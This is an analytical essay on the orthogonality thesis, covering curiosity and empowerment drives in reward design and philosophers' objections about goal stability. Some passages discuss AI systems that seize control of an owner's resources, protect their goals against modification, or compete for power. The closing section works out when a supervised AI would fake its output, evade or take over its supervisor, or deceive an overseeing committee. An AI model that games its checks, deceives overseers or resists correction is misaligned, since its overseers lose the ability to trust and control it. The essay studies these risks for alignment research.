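Here *G(R)* is the agent learning from the internal reward *R*, *M* is its environment, and *h* is the history the agent produces there. *U<sub>O</sub>(h)* is the designer's score for that history, and 𝓡 is the set of candidate internal rewards. If 𝓡 includes the designer's objective, the best internal reward in the set can't do worse than that objective would.

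Singh, Lewis and colleagues use the same formula in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* to explain why animals are curious. Reproductive success replaces the designer's objective, and evolution is the search process. Animals that enjoy exploring may leave more descendants than those that enjoy only food and sex, because what they learn by exploring is useful later.

There is good evidence that curiosity is built into animals. Psychologists once thought that animals might learn to like exploring because it led to food or relief from pain, but Singh and colleagues review evidence against this. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that it brings rewards. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. An animal also loses interest in a learned signal for food if food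 stops following it, but exploring stays attractive even when food doesn't follow. A machine might not need to acquire curiosity in the same way animals did.

### Birds, worms and boxes

In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, a simulated bird lives in three short corridors, each with a dead end. A worm lies at one of the dead ends. When the bird eats it, another appears at one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches the same square. It lives for 10,000 steps, and the designer's score is the number of worms it eats.

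The bird learns a seriously flawed model of its surroundings and plans with it. The model assumes that the bird's current observation contains everything relevant, so the bird can't use its memory of which ends it has just checked. The model also predicts food where the bird has found it before.

The candidate rewards combined a reward for eating with a reward for novelty. The novelty reward for an action was 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. Repeating an action immediately earned 0, and repeating it after ten steps earned 0.9. The best combination gave novelty nearly seven times as much weight as eating.

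| What the bird's reward depends on | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| Nothing, so it moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| The best combination found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

A bird that wanted only worms usually got stuck and ate about one in its whole life. The bird with the novelty reward kept moving through the corridors systematically and ate hundreds. However, this comparison overstates the benefit of curiosity, because the first bird always chose the action that was best according to its faulty model and never tried anything else. Even a bird that moved at random did far better than the first bird.

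Better memory also improved results more than curiosity did. Sorg and colleagues ran the experiment for 200,000 steps and added a planner that kept track of where it had already looked. The planner ate about 115 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with about 75 for the bird with the novelty reward. The novelty reward made up for much, but not all, of the bird's limited memory.

Singh and colleagues' other experiment is harder to dismiss, because the agents could already explore by taking random actions. Each agent lived in a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two of the four corners. After opening a box, the agent had one step to eat the food inside before it escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime, so nothing the agent did then could immediately improve its score.

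Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions. The best one for this version penalised the agent by 0.05 at most steps when it was hungry, but only 0.01 when it had just opened a box. So the agent spent the first half of its life playing with the boxes. By the time the food arrived, it had learned to reach and open them, and it then ran back and forth between the two. Agents whose reward depended only on eating mostly waited beside one box for it to close again.

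A drive to play can be too strong as well as too weak. Some of the other reward functions made agents open the boxes even more often, but these agents didn't always stop to eat.

The agent in this experiment began as a novice, but the search that chose its reward had tested each candidate over many complete lifetimes, so the reward already contained the information that boxes would be useful. This explains how a beginner can explore sensibly before it has learned anything. But a designer could also store that information as a belief. A machine that started out believing that boxes would later contain food would have a reason to practise opening them, provided it could plan that far ahead.

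Even the agents rewarded only for eating benefited from something like built-in curiosity. The reward function that worked best for them penalized them slightly for each step they spent hungry, and their initial estimates of future reward were close to zero. Every action they tried therefore turned out worse than expected, which made untried actions look better. Excessive optimism of this kind can make a learner explore without any reward for novelty.

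### Why the advantage depends on limits

Sorg and colleagues also tested a bird that could see the worm but could plan only a certain number of steps ahead. From the worst starting position, it needed to look eight steps ahead to find a path to the worm. A bird that looks three steps ahead when the worm is five steps away finds no reward on any path it considers, so its options look equal and it wanders at random. A reward for actions it hasn't taken recently makes it search the corridors in an orderly way until it is close enough to plan a path to the worm.

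The novelty reward helped birds with intermediate planning depths, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would have. It made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan, because that bird moved at random whatever its reward was. It also made no difference to birds that could look at least eight steps ahead, because they already behaved optimally.

An agent without limits would never gain from an internal reward that differs from the designer's objective, because if given the objective directly, it would find the behaviour with the highest expected score. A limited agent can't always find that behaviour, so the designer may be able to choose a different reward that leads it to score higher on the objective than it would if given the objective itself.

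"Without limits" here means more than having unlimited computing power. AIXI has that, but a bad prior can still keep it from exploring, so it might well benefit from a different reward. Sorg thinks real agents will often have such limits too, because the world is too large for them to model or learn exactly. A superintelligence would probably also have them, though the drives that help it might be very different from those that help a simulated bird.

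Sometimes the best drive is the opposite of curiosity, an aversion to what the learner can't predict. In another of Sorg and colleagues' experiments, the bird had to get past a dark room covering two squares that its sensors couldn't tell apart. A bird rewarded only for eating kept going in and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes emerge on the other. It ate about 14 worms per 1,000 steps. The best internal reward strongly penalised the bird for visiting places that its model predicted badly, and gave only a small bonus for novelty. With this reward, the bird took the long way round and ate about 90 worms per 1,000 steps, almost as many as possible. A reward for visiting unpredictable places would have given it a reason to stay in the dark room.

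Searching for a good reward also takes computing power, which the designer could use for deeper planning instead. In *Strong Mitigation* (2012), Bratman, Singh and colleagues built agents that learned a better internal reward while acting, and counted the time this took. In a small foraging world, these agents did better than ordinary planners when each decision had to take less than about 0.22 milliseconds, but ordinary planners did better with more time.

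Bratman and colleagues found a similar advantage in the board game Othello, which has about 10<sup>28</sup> positions. Learning a reward sometimes nearly doubled the time per move, but agents that did so still played better than ordinary planners given the same computing time. However, these agents learned rewards for having pieces on particular squares, not for novelty. These experiments make a strong case that limited agents can benefit from built-in drives, but they support curiosity in particular only where the agent's main problem is that it doesn't explore enough.

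### Drives for the beginning of training

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that any system that learns by reinforcement in a complicated world will have serious trouble exploring enough. In his view, most human motivations come from evolution, while most human intelligence comes from learning within a lifetime. The human reward system evolved through a vast number of variations, but Byrnes expects AI developers to write a reward function by hand. He expects them to include curiosity in it because they will find that their systems don't become capable without it. He points out that developers already use curiosity rewards, which aren't very complicated, and that much simpler animals than humans seem to be curious.

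Byrnes thinks curiosity is probably essential only early in training. Once a system understands its own thinking well enough, its developers could perhaps switch the drive off without making it less capable. He compares this to reading an extremely boring book because it will help with something important, even though curiosity makes the reader want to put it down.

One critic worried that an AI without curiosity would miss things when circumstances changed, such as a fire hose that could help it rescue someone from a burning house. Byrnes replied that a chess program doesn't need a built-in desire to protect its queen, even though losing the queen is usually bad. AlphaZero learned when to protect its queen by playing against itself. Similarly, an intelligent machine could notice that it kept missing useful options and correct this. The analogy is convincing for a machine that is already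 intelligent but less so for a beginner, because chess provides a clear result at the end of every game and the real world often doesn't.

Byrnes considers it bad news for alignment that curiosity may be necessary. He imagines an AI that wants to save him from a fire but is also very curious about what people do when they are burning. As long as the AI wants knowledge for its own sake, it has a reason to act against human interests.

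Designers can change a reward while a system is still learning. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) includes an example in which the learner starts by choosing among all its actions at random. The designer first penalises only the worst action and gives full reward for all the others, even the other bad ones. Once the learner has dropped the worst action, the designer penalises the next worst as well, and so on. A reward that suits a beginner can therefore be wrong for the same system later. But changing the reward only changes what training encourages, and a system that has already come to value discovery may keep valuing it after the designer stops rewarding it.

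Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, gives built-in drives a larger and more lasting role. He thinks that curiosity and empowerment explain most of human behaviour, and that a generally intelligent machine could hardly do without them. Empowerment is the amount of influence an agent's actions have over what happens next. Researchers define it as the greatest possible mutual information between the agent's action *A* and the resulting state *S′*:

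$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the resulting state. Someone at a crossroads who can reliably take any of four roads has an empowerment of two bits, since it takes two yes-or-no questions to identify one of four outcomes. A prisoner whose actions make no difference has an empowerment of zero. An agent that seeks empowerment would pick up a key even if it didn't yet want anything behind the door it unlocks.

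Cannell's main argument is that the real world has no points to score, unlike a video game. Hunger and thirst are soon satisfied, so they can't provide enough feedback to train a brain. But knowledge and control are useful for almost any long-term goal, and a learner can pursue them from the start. A baby that hears people talking can learn what speech sounds like, then practise moving its vocal tract until it can reliably produce the same sounds.

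Byrnes agrees that a learner needs some such drive early on, but thinks curiosity alone would have no direction. A machine could spend for ever studying the colours of pebbles, or internally running Rule 110, a very simple procedure that generates endlessly complicated patterns. Byrnes therefore thinks people also have a built-in tendency to pay attention to other people, and that a powerful AI would need one too. Cannell replies that empowerment avoids this lack of direction because it is about influencing the outside world.

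They differ more sharply about what follows for the machine's goals. Byrnes suggests that a developer could reward an AI both for curiosity and for increasing the developer's bank balance, which would give it a drive that no human is born with. Cannell agrees that someone could do this, but expects that a sufficiently capable AI would take control of the account and have no further use for its owner. He thinks that making a powerful AI reliably pursue paperclips would be about as hard as making it reliably pursue human values, and that most attempts at either would produce a weak AI or one that simply sought power.

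Cannell's view challenges the practical form of the orthogonality thesis, but it isn't a reason for reassurance. He considers curiosity and empowerment completely unsafe without other drives to restrain them. He does expect AI to acquire broadly human values from human culture, but that is a separate claim about what AI will learn from.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun also wants to build drives into machines, but to control them. In a design he published in 2022, a machine predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses those with the lowest expected cost. Part of this cost stays fixed as the machine learns, and works somewhat like pain or hunger. LeCun suggested that this part could include a term that encourages the machine to seek new situations. In 2025 he described the approach as building machines that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails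 such as empathy and submission to humans. If this works, a machine could have a permanent curiosity drive and still do what its designers want. It is much less clear whether anyone can write down a suitable cost for empathy.

Andreas Elpidorou, a philosopher who studies boredom, argues in Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?* that autonomous learners also need boredom, which alerts them that a situation is unsatisfactory and pushes them to find something else to do. Without it, they might learn the same fact over and over, or sit idle. The bird that ate one worm in 10,000 steps was similarly stuck, and the reward that helped it was essentially a penalty for repetition.

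Elpidorou warns that bored people have set forests on fire and stolen a tank, and that bored machines might also misbehave. But a bird that gets less reward for repeating itself has no reason to start fires, so the danger depends on what other goals a machine has and what it can do. A machine can also get bored too easily. Lenat noticed that research often slows for a while before the next burst of discoveries. He made EURISKO keep working on one topic for minutes or even days, because a program that moved on as soon as progress slowed would make only superficial discoveries in many fields.

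### The objective selects the drive

Even if these writers are right that a limited learner needs a curiosity drive, the optimal reward problem gives a reason to doubt that this restricts the goals a designer can choose. The designer's objective, *U<sub>O</sub>* in the formula, determines which internal reward is selected. If the designer wanted the bird to photograph worms instead of eating them, the same search would probably still favour a strong novelty reward, because the bird would still have to find the worms.

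The best internal reward may even look like the opposite of the designer's objective. Sorg describes a simulated world in which the designer's objective gives an agent 0.04 points for eating a worm and 1 point for eating a fish, but the agent must use a worm as bait to catch a fish. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best internal reward strongly encouraged eating worms and strongly discouraged eating fish, because the agent wouldn't have had enough time to benefit from learning to fish. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best internal reward did the reverse.

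This reply assumes that the designer can state the objective. Bratman and colleagues make that assumption explicitly, and it is easy to satisfy when the objective is as simple as eating worms. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) more realistically assumes that a designer's preferences are too complicated to specify exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation. A search for the best internal reward would then find the reward that best served the approximation. This is a serious problem, but it would also affect a machine without curiosity.

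Searching for a good reward also requires observing how each candidate performs. Singh and colleagues could run their agents through thousands of lifetimes because a failed agent did no harm. Nobody could safely test a superintelligence that way, and a reward that worked well for weaker systems might not work for a stronger one.

Even when the search succeeds, the agent's goal is the internal reward, not the designer's objective. Pursuing the reward serves that objective in the environments where the designer tested the agent, but may not elsewhere. Evolution selected human drives because they led to more descendants, yet people use contraception and read about black holes for pleasure. A designer who needs to build in curiosity can still use almost any objective to select for it, but the resulting machine may pursue a different goal.

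## The view that intelligence and goals cannot be separated

A machine that ends up with a different goal from the one its designer wanted doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis, because it is still highly intelligent and still has a goal, perhaps a very strange one. Some critics make the more fundamental objection that a mind's goals depend on how well it thinks, so becoming more intelligent will change some goals and make others impossible to keep. Their arguments don't depend on an intelligent machine discovering what is morally right, and several of these critics expect such a machine to be dangerous.

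### Too clever for pi

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Ben Goertzel argued about whether a superintelligence could really have a goal that most people would call stupid. Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, which studied the safety of general AI, and Goertzel was trying to build general AI. Goertzel allowed that any level of intelligence might be compatible with any goal in principle, but he didn't see why anyone should care. He proposed instead an "interdependency thesis" that intelligence and final goals depend on each other in practice, so minds at different levels of intelligence would tend to have different goals.

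Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare. Goertzel replied that calculating pi is a simple operation that doesn't need a superintelligence, so a superintelligence is unlikely to have it as a goal. He expected that if someone did build one with this goal and connected it to the real world, something would subvert the goal and the machine would end up pursuing a less idiotic one.

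Pi is a poor example for Goertzel's purpose because a goal can be very easy to state and still provide unlimited work for an intelligent mind. A commenter pointed out that some people happily spend their working lives on pi, inventing faster algorithms, proving theorems about its digits and building special supercomputers to calculate more of them. Goertzel also didn't explain what would subvert the goal, and Muehlhauser said he was still confused about why an intelligent system would decide that its final goal was stupid and change it.

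The interdependency thesis could still be true. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (previously the Singularity Institute), gives better examples in the discussion of her essay *The Obliqueness Thesis*. An animal whose brain is too simple for social life is unlikely to have the values of a social animal, and an animal that can't do mathematics won't care about elegant proofs. These examples show that some goals need a certain amount of intelligence, but not that intelligence gets rid of simple goals.

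Goertzel's thesis doesn't affect the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, as he more or less says himself. It would affect the practical form if the correlation were strong enough to rule out some goals. His impatience with talk of mere possibility is reasonable, because people sometimes rely on it too much. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers for defending the modest claim that an unfriendly superintelligence is possible, then arguing as if they had shown that one is likely.

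### Why an agent would protect its goal

Muehlhauser's reply relies on an argument that people often illustrate with a story about Gandhi. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die and can foresee that he would kill people if he took it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) applies the same reasoning to a paperclip maximizer that considers switching to thumbtacks. It would judge the switch by the number of paperclips, just as the machine offered a pill for curiosity judged it by what it already wanted.

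The argument applies to stupid goals as well as sensible ones, so it is a good answer to anyone who expects a superintelligence to lose interest in making paperclips. Learning where a goal came from needn't weaken it either. People who know that their love for their children is a product of evolution still love them.

Goertzel thought it was naive to see a superhuman mind as something that optimizes. A dog might think of humans as creatures that eat and mate, which is true but leaves out most of what we do. He may be right that "goal" is too crude a concept for such a mind. If so, the orthogonality thesis would not apply to it, but neither would his own prediction that its goals would be less idiotic.

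The Gandhi argument also assumes that an agent can keep track of what it wants and why. Pei Wang, a computer scientist who designed a reasoning system called NARS, thinks that real minds can't always do this. For Wang, intelligence is the ability to adapt and solve problems with too little knowledge and time. Such a system gets some goals from its designers and derives others as means to them. If it has to keep a room warm and believes that shutting the window will help, it acquires the goal of shutting the window. It can then act on this goal without repeating the reasoning, so it may keep shutting the window after the weather turns warm and the room no longer needs heating.

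Checking every derived goal against the original ones would soon become impossible. If each goal led to three more, the tenth round alone would produce 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, new goals. Wang concludes that derived goals can become independent of the goals they came from and even conflict with them. A system that learned to investigate strange things because this helped with its work could end up investigating them even when it didn't help.

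This is a problem for designers, and the Gandhi argument doesn't solve it, because an agent can't protect a goal from changes it doesn't notice. A clever system could recheck the derived goals that affect its behaviour most, but it would probably miss some. However, Wang's argument gives no reason to expect the drift to go in any particular direction. Armstrong makes a similar point about critics who expect all superintelligences to end up with the same few goals. If designers can't reach the goals they aim for, he asks, why shouldn't accidents and faulty programming produce a wider range of goals instead of a narrower one? Wang's argument therefore suggests that a machine's goal is harder for a designer to choose, but it doesn't count against the weak form and gives little reason to think that any goal is out of reach.

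The physicist David Deutsch thinks a general intelligence could deliberately change its goals. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that such a mind, unlike ordinary AI, can create new explanations, and that nobody can list in advance the ideas it will never consider. A chess program can only try to win, but a general intelligence could play because it enjoyed chess, try to produce an amusing arrangement of pieces, or refuse to play. It could also criticise and reject any goal its designers gave it, as it could any other idea.

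If Deutsch means that no general intelligence could have a permanent final goal, his view contradicts even the weak form of the orthogonality thesis. But a mind can consider an idea without having a reason to adopt it. Gandhi could think about murder without finding a reason to commit it. A paperclip maximizer could likewise understand every argument for making thumbtacks and reject them all because none leads to more paperclips. Deutsch would need to show that a creative mind can't have a fixed standard for judging its other ideas. Humans may not have one, but they are the only example of creative minds, and others could be different.

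### Land and the will to think

Nick Land, a British philosopher who wrote about the thesis on his blog Xenosystems, thinks the Gandhi story avoids the difficult case, because Gandhi knows exactly what the pill will do. In Land's version, the pill will make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't predict without first becoming more intelligent. Land sees only two choices: Gandhi can take the pill, which shows what Land calls the will to think, or refuse it and put his present values above intelligence. Land thinks refusal defeats itself, since Gandhi can't defend it without relying on thought, and people who refuse will lose to those who accept.

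One critic replied that Gandhi could instead look for a safer way to become more intelligent, or first work out what it would mean to preserve his values. But Land has found a gap in the argument for goal stability. Suppose a pill makes a paperclip maximizer ten times as productive, with a 10% chance of replacing its goal. If the machine makes 1,000 paperclips a year now, it can expect 0.9 × 10,000 = 9,000 after taking the pill, so it should take it. If a similar pill is available the next year, the same reasoning applies. After ten pills, the chance that the machine still wants paperclips is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, and after twenty it is about 12%. An agent that cares only about its present goal can therefore have good reason to take risks that will probably destroy that goal eventually.

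The example supports Land's prediction that becoming more intelligent will change an agent's values, but not his view of what they will change into. Land believes that the only stable goal for an advanced mind is more intelligence. He argues that nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating something that was useful for survival, and that intelligence is the most useful thing of all. In his view, a mind has to want to think in order to think well, so a superintelligence devoted to paperclips isn't realistic. As evidence, he notes that evolution failed to make humans devote themselves to spreading their genes. Yudkowsky uses the same fact to argue that designers will find it hard to give an AI the goals they want.

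A machine does need some reason to think, but wanting paperclips can provide one. A paperclip maximizer would act differently from a machine that valued intelligence for its own sake only when thinking and making paperclips competed for the same resources. Near the end of the universe, for example, only the maximizer would stop improving its mind and turn its computers into paperclips. Taylor credits Land with inspiring many of her ideas, but she rejects the claim that all goals converge to one point as intelligence increases, partly because something like a paperclip maximizer seems possible and coherent. If Land's claim were true of every possible mind, the weak form of the orthogonality thesis would be false, but his argument from survival is about minds that have to compete, so it is an objection to the practical form.

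### Selection and the early winner

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, develops this part of Land's view and drops some of his bolder claims. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer could exist, and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality. It denies that a superintelligence that improves itself among competitors is likely to stay devoted to such a simple goal. To do so, according to the essay, the machine would have to manage five things at once:

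- learn enough science, economics and strategy to defeat its rivals;
- keep a coherent idea of what a paperclip is while its understanding of the world changes radically;
- go on treating paperclips as its final goal after discovering that it acquired this goal by accident;
- resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable;
- defend its future against competitors that pursue power and intelligence directly.

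Not all of these problems are specific to wanting paperclips. Every competitor has to learn science and strategy, and discovering that a goal arose by accident is not a problem if the machine doesn't care how it arose. The other three are more serious. A machine that refuses useful changes because they threaten its goal may fall behind a rival that accepts them. It also has to keep redefining "paperclip" as the terms it uses to describe the world change.

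The usual reply to this view is that a paperclip maximizer could pursue science and power "for now" and make paperclips later. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a machine can behave curiously without having curiosity as a final value, but argues that selection also depends on whether the machine's motives survive reflection, new ideas about the world and surprises.

Even a small disadvantage could matter over a long competition. Suppose a power-seeking machine increases its resources by 10% a year and a paperclip maximizer by 9.5%. If they start equal, the power-seeker will have about 1.6 times as much after a century and about 95 times as much after a thousand years. But if the paperclip maximizer starts with 100 times as much, the power-seeker will need just over a thousand years to catch up, and the paperclip maximizer could use its lead to destroy it before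 then.

The last case is an early winner, which may have no competitors and so face no selection pressure. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* suggests this may be the best objection to its argument, but replies that staying in control of everything would itself be a very hard problem. The winner would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its own descendants. A commenter suggested that staying in control might not be so hard, since the largest organised powers on Earth have tended to control a growing share of its resources. The author answered that Rome and the British Empire had no equals in their own worlds and still fell apart.

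The comparison with empires is weak evidence, because empires consist of people who disagree, die and have to be replaced, whereas a machine might run exact copies of itself. And even if staying in control takes great intelligence, which gives the winner a reason to become more intelligent, its final goal could still be to make paperclips.

Competition may not favour intelligence. Another commenter pointed out that ants are enormously successful because they suit their particular environments. Software that replicated easily and copied useful methods from competing programs might win by being quick, numerous and varied, without being very clever. In that case, selection wouldn't produce a superintelligence, whatever its goals.

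Other commenters said that the essay was attacking a claim that defenders of orthogonality don't make, that machines are equally likely to win a fight whatever their goals. The strong form is about how hard it would be for someone who understood intelligence deeply and had no competitors to build a paperclip maximizer. Their criticism of the essay's title is fair, but the essay's argument still bears on the practical form, at least if many machines of similar power compete for a long time.

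Unusually for this debate, the essay names five findings that would count against it. More capable models might keep their literal training targets even when their understanding of the world changed greatly. Systems that modified themselves might protect the goals they inherited without becoming more interested in general power. Machines that pursued intelligence might regularly lose to machines with narrow targets. Reflection might not disturb narrow goals, in people or in AIs. Finally, a single system might take control and fix a simple goal in place before selection could act. Waiting to observe the last of these would be dangerous, but researchers could begin to look for the others in existing systems, though a system's actual goal may differ from its training target from the start.

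### Changing a goal to please the neighbours

Miller and colleagues describe how competitors can change an agent's goal without destroying the agent. Others may treat an agent differently once they know what it wants, whereas the Gandhi argument assumes that a new goal only affects what the agent itself does next. They imagine a villain who can read a machine's utility function and threatens to destroy everything the machine values unless it adopts a different one. Because the villain would detect any pretence, the machine serves its old goal best by actually giving it up.

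Less dramatic cases could be common. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that visibly hates receiving less than $80 will probably get $80. An agent whose promises nobody trusts might give itself a strong dislike of breaking them. A paperclip maximizer that expected enemies could even make itself hate green paperclips, so that its enemies would make them to hurt it and increase the total number of paperclips.

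A change like this is worthwhile only if other agents matter to the machine and can see at least part of its utility function, and if the machine expects the change to serve its old goal. A series of changes that each meet this last condition can still turn out badly in the long run. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer could each make 100 of their favourite item alone, but 150 each if they trusted one another. They both switch to valuing the two items equally, at half a point each. Then a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens them with war. War would leave them with 50 of each item, worth 50 points. If they join the stronger machine, there will be 400 thumbtacks and no paperclips, worth 200 points. They join, and the original paperclip maximizer has reduced paperclip production from 100 to zero in two voluntary steps. It could have prevented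 this by making the first change in a way that ruled out later changes that were bad for paperclips.

Miller and colleagues think the pressure on machines to change their goals would be greatest where many of them have the same technology, don't cooperate to limit competition, and would not survive falling slightly behind. Each could gain a small advantage by giving more weight to being a useful ally or a dangerous enemy, and less to its original goal. The survivors might end up with nearly the same utility function. A machine far more powerful than everyone else, by contrast, would have no reason to change its goal.

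Miller and colleagues call this a violation of "strong" orthogonality, but they use the word differently. Their strong thesis holds that intelligence and goals can be combined freely in every environment, while their weak thesis requires only that each combination be possible in some environment. Their argument implies that a machine may not keep the goal it starts with, which affects the practical form of the thesis wherever there are other powerful agents. It doesn't show that wanting paperclips makes a machine less intelligent or that nobody could build a paperclip maximizer. They add that their analysis gives no reason to think general AI is less risky.

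### Taylor's oblique minds

Taylor thinks that values are neither independent of intelligence, as on the strong form, nor bound to converge, as Land believes. She calls them oblique, meaning that they lie at some angle in between. As she reads it, the strong form implies that a programmer could write an agent by writing its intelligence and its goal separately and joining them with a little extra code:

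$$K(\text{agent}) \approx K(\text{intelligence}) + K(\text{goal}) + c$$

Here *K* is the length of the code needed for each part, and *c* is a constant. Taylor objects that some goals can reuse code that a mind already uses for thinking. For example, a mind that understands the world through mathematical structures would need less extra code to value certain structures than to value paperclips.

How much this matters depends on where minds come from. Suppose reusing machinery makes a goal ten bits shorter to write. That saving is negligible for an engineer who has already written millions of bits. But in the standard mathematical model that favours short programs, each extra bit halves a program's probability, so a mind with the longer goal would be 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000, times less likely. The shorter goal would therefore be much more common if minds arose by something like a random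 search. Taylor's objection thus weakens the idea that all goals are equally likely more than it weakens the strong form as most of its defenders understand it.

She also argues that intelligence should make an agent's preferences more consistent. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a little for each exchange and end up with the fruit they started with. Intelligent agents should learn to avoid such losses, which would bring their preferences closer to a utility function. Simple agents can't do the calculations that full consistency requires. This does connect intelligence to values, but it concerns their form more than their content, since a consistent agent can want paperclips as easily as anything else.

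Taylor also questions whether values are separate from beliefs. Suppose one machine thinks steel is equally likely to be cheap or expensive next year, and values a paperclip the same in either case. Another thinks cheap steel is twice as likely as expensive steel, but values a paperclip half as much if steel is cheap. The second machine's expected utility for any plan is two-thirds of the first machine's, so they will always choose the same plan. Nobody could tell from their choices which machine had which beliefs and values. Since beliefs change with intelligence, Taylor suspects that values do too. She considers this argument weaker than the one from consistency. A programmer who wrote the two machines could tell them apart by reading their code, though this would be much harder with a neural network.

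Taylor's model of how values might change comes from logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. A growing number of programs bet on whether each statement is true, and a theorem prover settles the bets it can. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so thinking longer never forces everyone to the same answer about them, but it keeps changing their probabilities to fit better with the system's other beliefs. Taylor expects an advanced mind's values to keep changing with thought in a similar way, though different minds could end up with different values.

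Taylor's most persuasive argument is that an agent has to express its goal in terms of what it thinks the world contains, and that intelligent agents revise those ideas. If a machine comes to describe the world as quantum fields, it needs a rule for which states of the fields count as paperclips. She thinks nobody has found a satisfactory general method for translating a goal from an old picture of the world into a new one, and that goals will probably get distorted. Miller and colleagues mention an extreme case, a machine with the goal of getting as many souls as possible into heaven, which then discovers that there is no heaven.

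Many goals would survive better than that. Someone who wanted to make diamonds before anyone knew chemistry could keep making them after learning that they are carbon. Some cases might be doubtful, such as artificial stones that only look like diamonds, but the person would still know roughly what to do. A commenter argued that the weak form holds despite all of Taylor's points, because an intelligent agent could have any coherent goal that somebody expressed accurately enough from the start. That seems right, and Taylor claims only that the weak form is in some doubt. Her argument does count against the strong form, since keeping an old goal through a series of scientific revolutions could take extra work that making paperclips for pay would not.

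### The price of a replaceable goal

*Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) argues that separating goals from the rest of a mind is possible but takes a great deal of computing power. An engineer can give a planner a new goal without changing the rest of the system, but the planner then has to plan every action. Many systems therefore learn directly which actions earn the most reward, which lets them act quickly but may leave them useless for any other goal.

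A delivery robot in a town with 1,000 junctions could find its way to one particular house using a table with 1,000 entries, each giving the turn to take at one junction. To reach a house at any junction by the same method, it would need a million entries. A map with four roads at each junction would take only about 4,000 entries, but the robot would then have to work out a route for each delivery. If it will only visit one house, the small table is the best choice.

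This doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis, because an engineer could make a small table for any of the houses. *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes between orthogonality in design, where somebody could build a system for any goal, and orthogonality at runtime, where a finished system could switch between goals. Its argument is only about runtime, and commenters objected that the thesis has always been about design. The argument doesn't affect the weak or strong form of the thesis. If anything, it suggests that a system with a narrow goal can take fewer resources to build.

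In practice, designers may not be able to train a system for one goal and then give it another. This may be less of a problem for a superintelligence than for the robot, since a superintelligence needs broad knowledge of the world whatever its goal. One commenter argued that large language models can already pursue any goal that a human might plausibly have, because they learned from human writing. Making paperclips at the expense of everything else might be a harder goal for them to pursue.

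### What a denier has to claim

Armstrong asks what someone would have to believe to deny the thesis. He argues that, in theory, an agent with unlimited computing power could pursue any goal, and could also design a smaller agent that fits into the real world and pursues the same goal. So anyone who denies the weak form has to name a goal for which this is impossible. They would have to believe that even a designer with unlimited intelligence would fail to build an agent with that goal, that a whole society would fail after a million years of trying, and that no form of training or evolution could produce one. They would also have to believe that the society itself couldn't pursue the goal effectively, because if it did, it would be such an agent.

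These are extraordinary claims, and most of the critics don't make them. Armstrong's starting point needs a correction, which he accepted from a commenter. His example of an unlimited agent was AIXI, which can only have goals about its own sense data. But his example of the society doesn't depend on AIXI. If aliens paid us enough, we could organise a civilisation around paperclips. The argument is convincing for the weak form of the thesis.

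Armstrong then asks what humans could build. He assumes that if they can build a mind as intelligent as a person, they can probably give it any goal that some person has had. Human goals range from a saint's to a serial killer's. Designers could extend the range by rewarding ever more extreme behaviour, by adding random changes, or by building an agent whose only aim is to frustrate another agent.

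His most general method relies on the fact that people will do almost anything as a means to something else. Employees assemble cars, write press releases they don't believe and design weapons, all to earn money for their own purposes. A designer could build an employee and a supervisor into one machine. The employee part has human-level intelligence and cares about something the supervisor part controls, such as the employee's survival or an internal reward. The supervisor doesn't have to be clever. It measures progress towards the designer's goal, rewards the employee for success, and punishes or erases it for failure. The machine as a whole therefore pursues whatever the supervisor can measure.

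This construction answers critics who think that an intelligent mind must have particular drives, because the employee can keep those drives. If a mind has to be curious, the supervisor could reward the employee with an interesting puzzle for every thousand paperclips. The construction would then combine real curiosity with a goal unrelated to it.

This arrangement works less well when the employee is clever. Suppose faking the paperclip count saves the employee effort worth 10 units, but the supervisor erases the employee if it detects the fraud, a loss of 1,000 units. Cheating is worthwhile if the supervisor catches fewer than one fraud in 100. An ordinary employee might not manage that against a good measuring system, but a much more intelligent one probably could. Making the punishment ten times worse would help only until the employee reduced its chance of being caught tenfold. An employee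 that could take control of the supervisor could avoid punishment altogether.

Armstrong anticipates this problem. For a superintelligence, he replaces the simple supervisor with a large committee of human-level AIs that checks everything the superintelligence does. Anyone who thinks this method can't work must believe that the superintelligence could always deceive the committee. Armstrong admits that this might be true of a "fantastically superhuman" mind, so the method supports the practical form only for minds up to some moderate level above ours.

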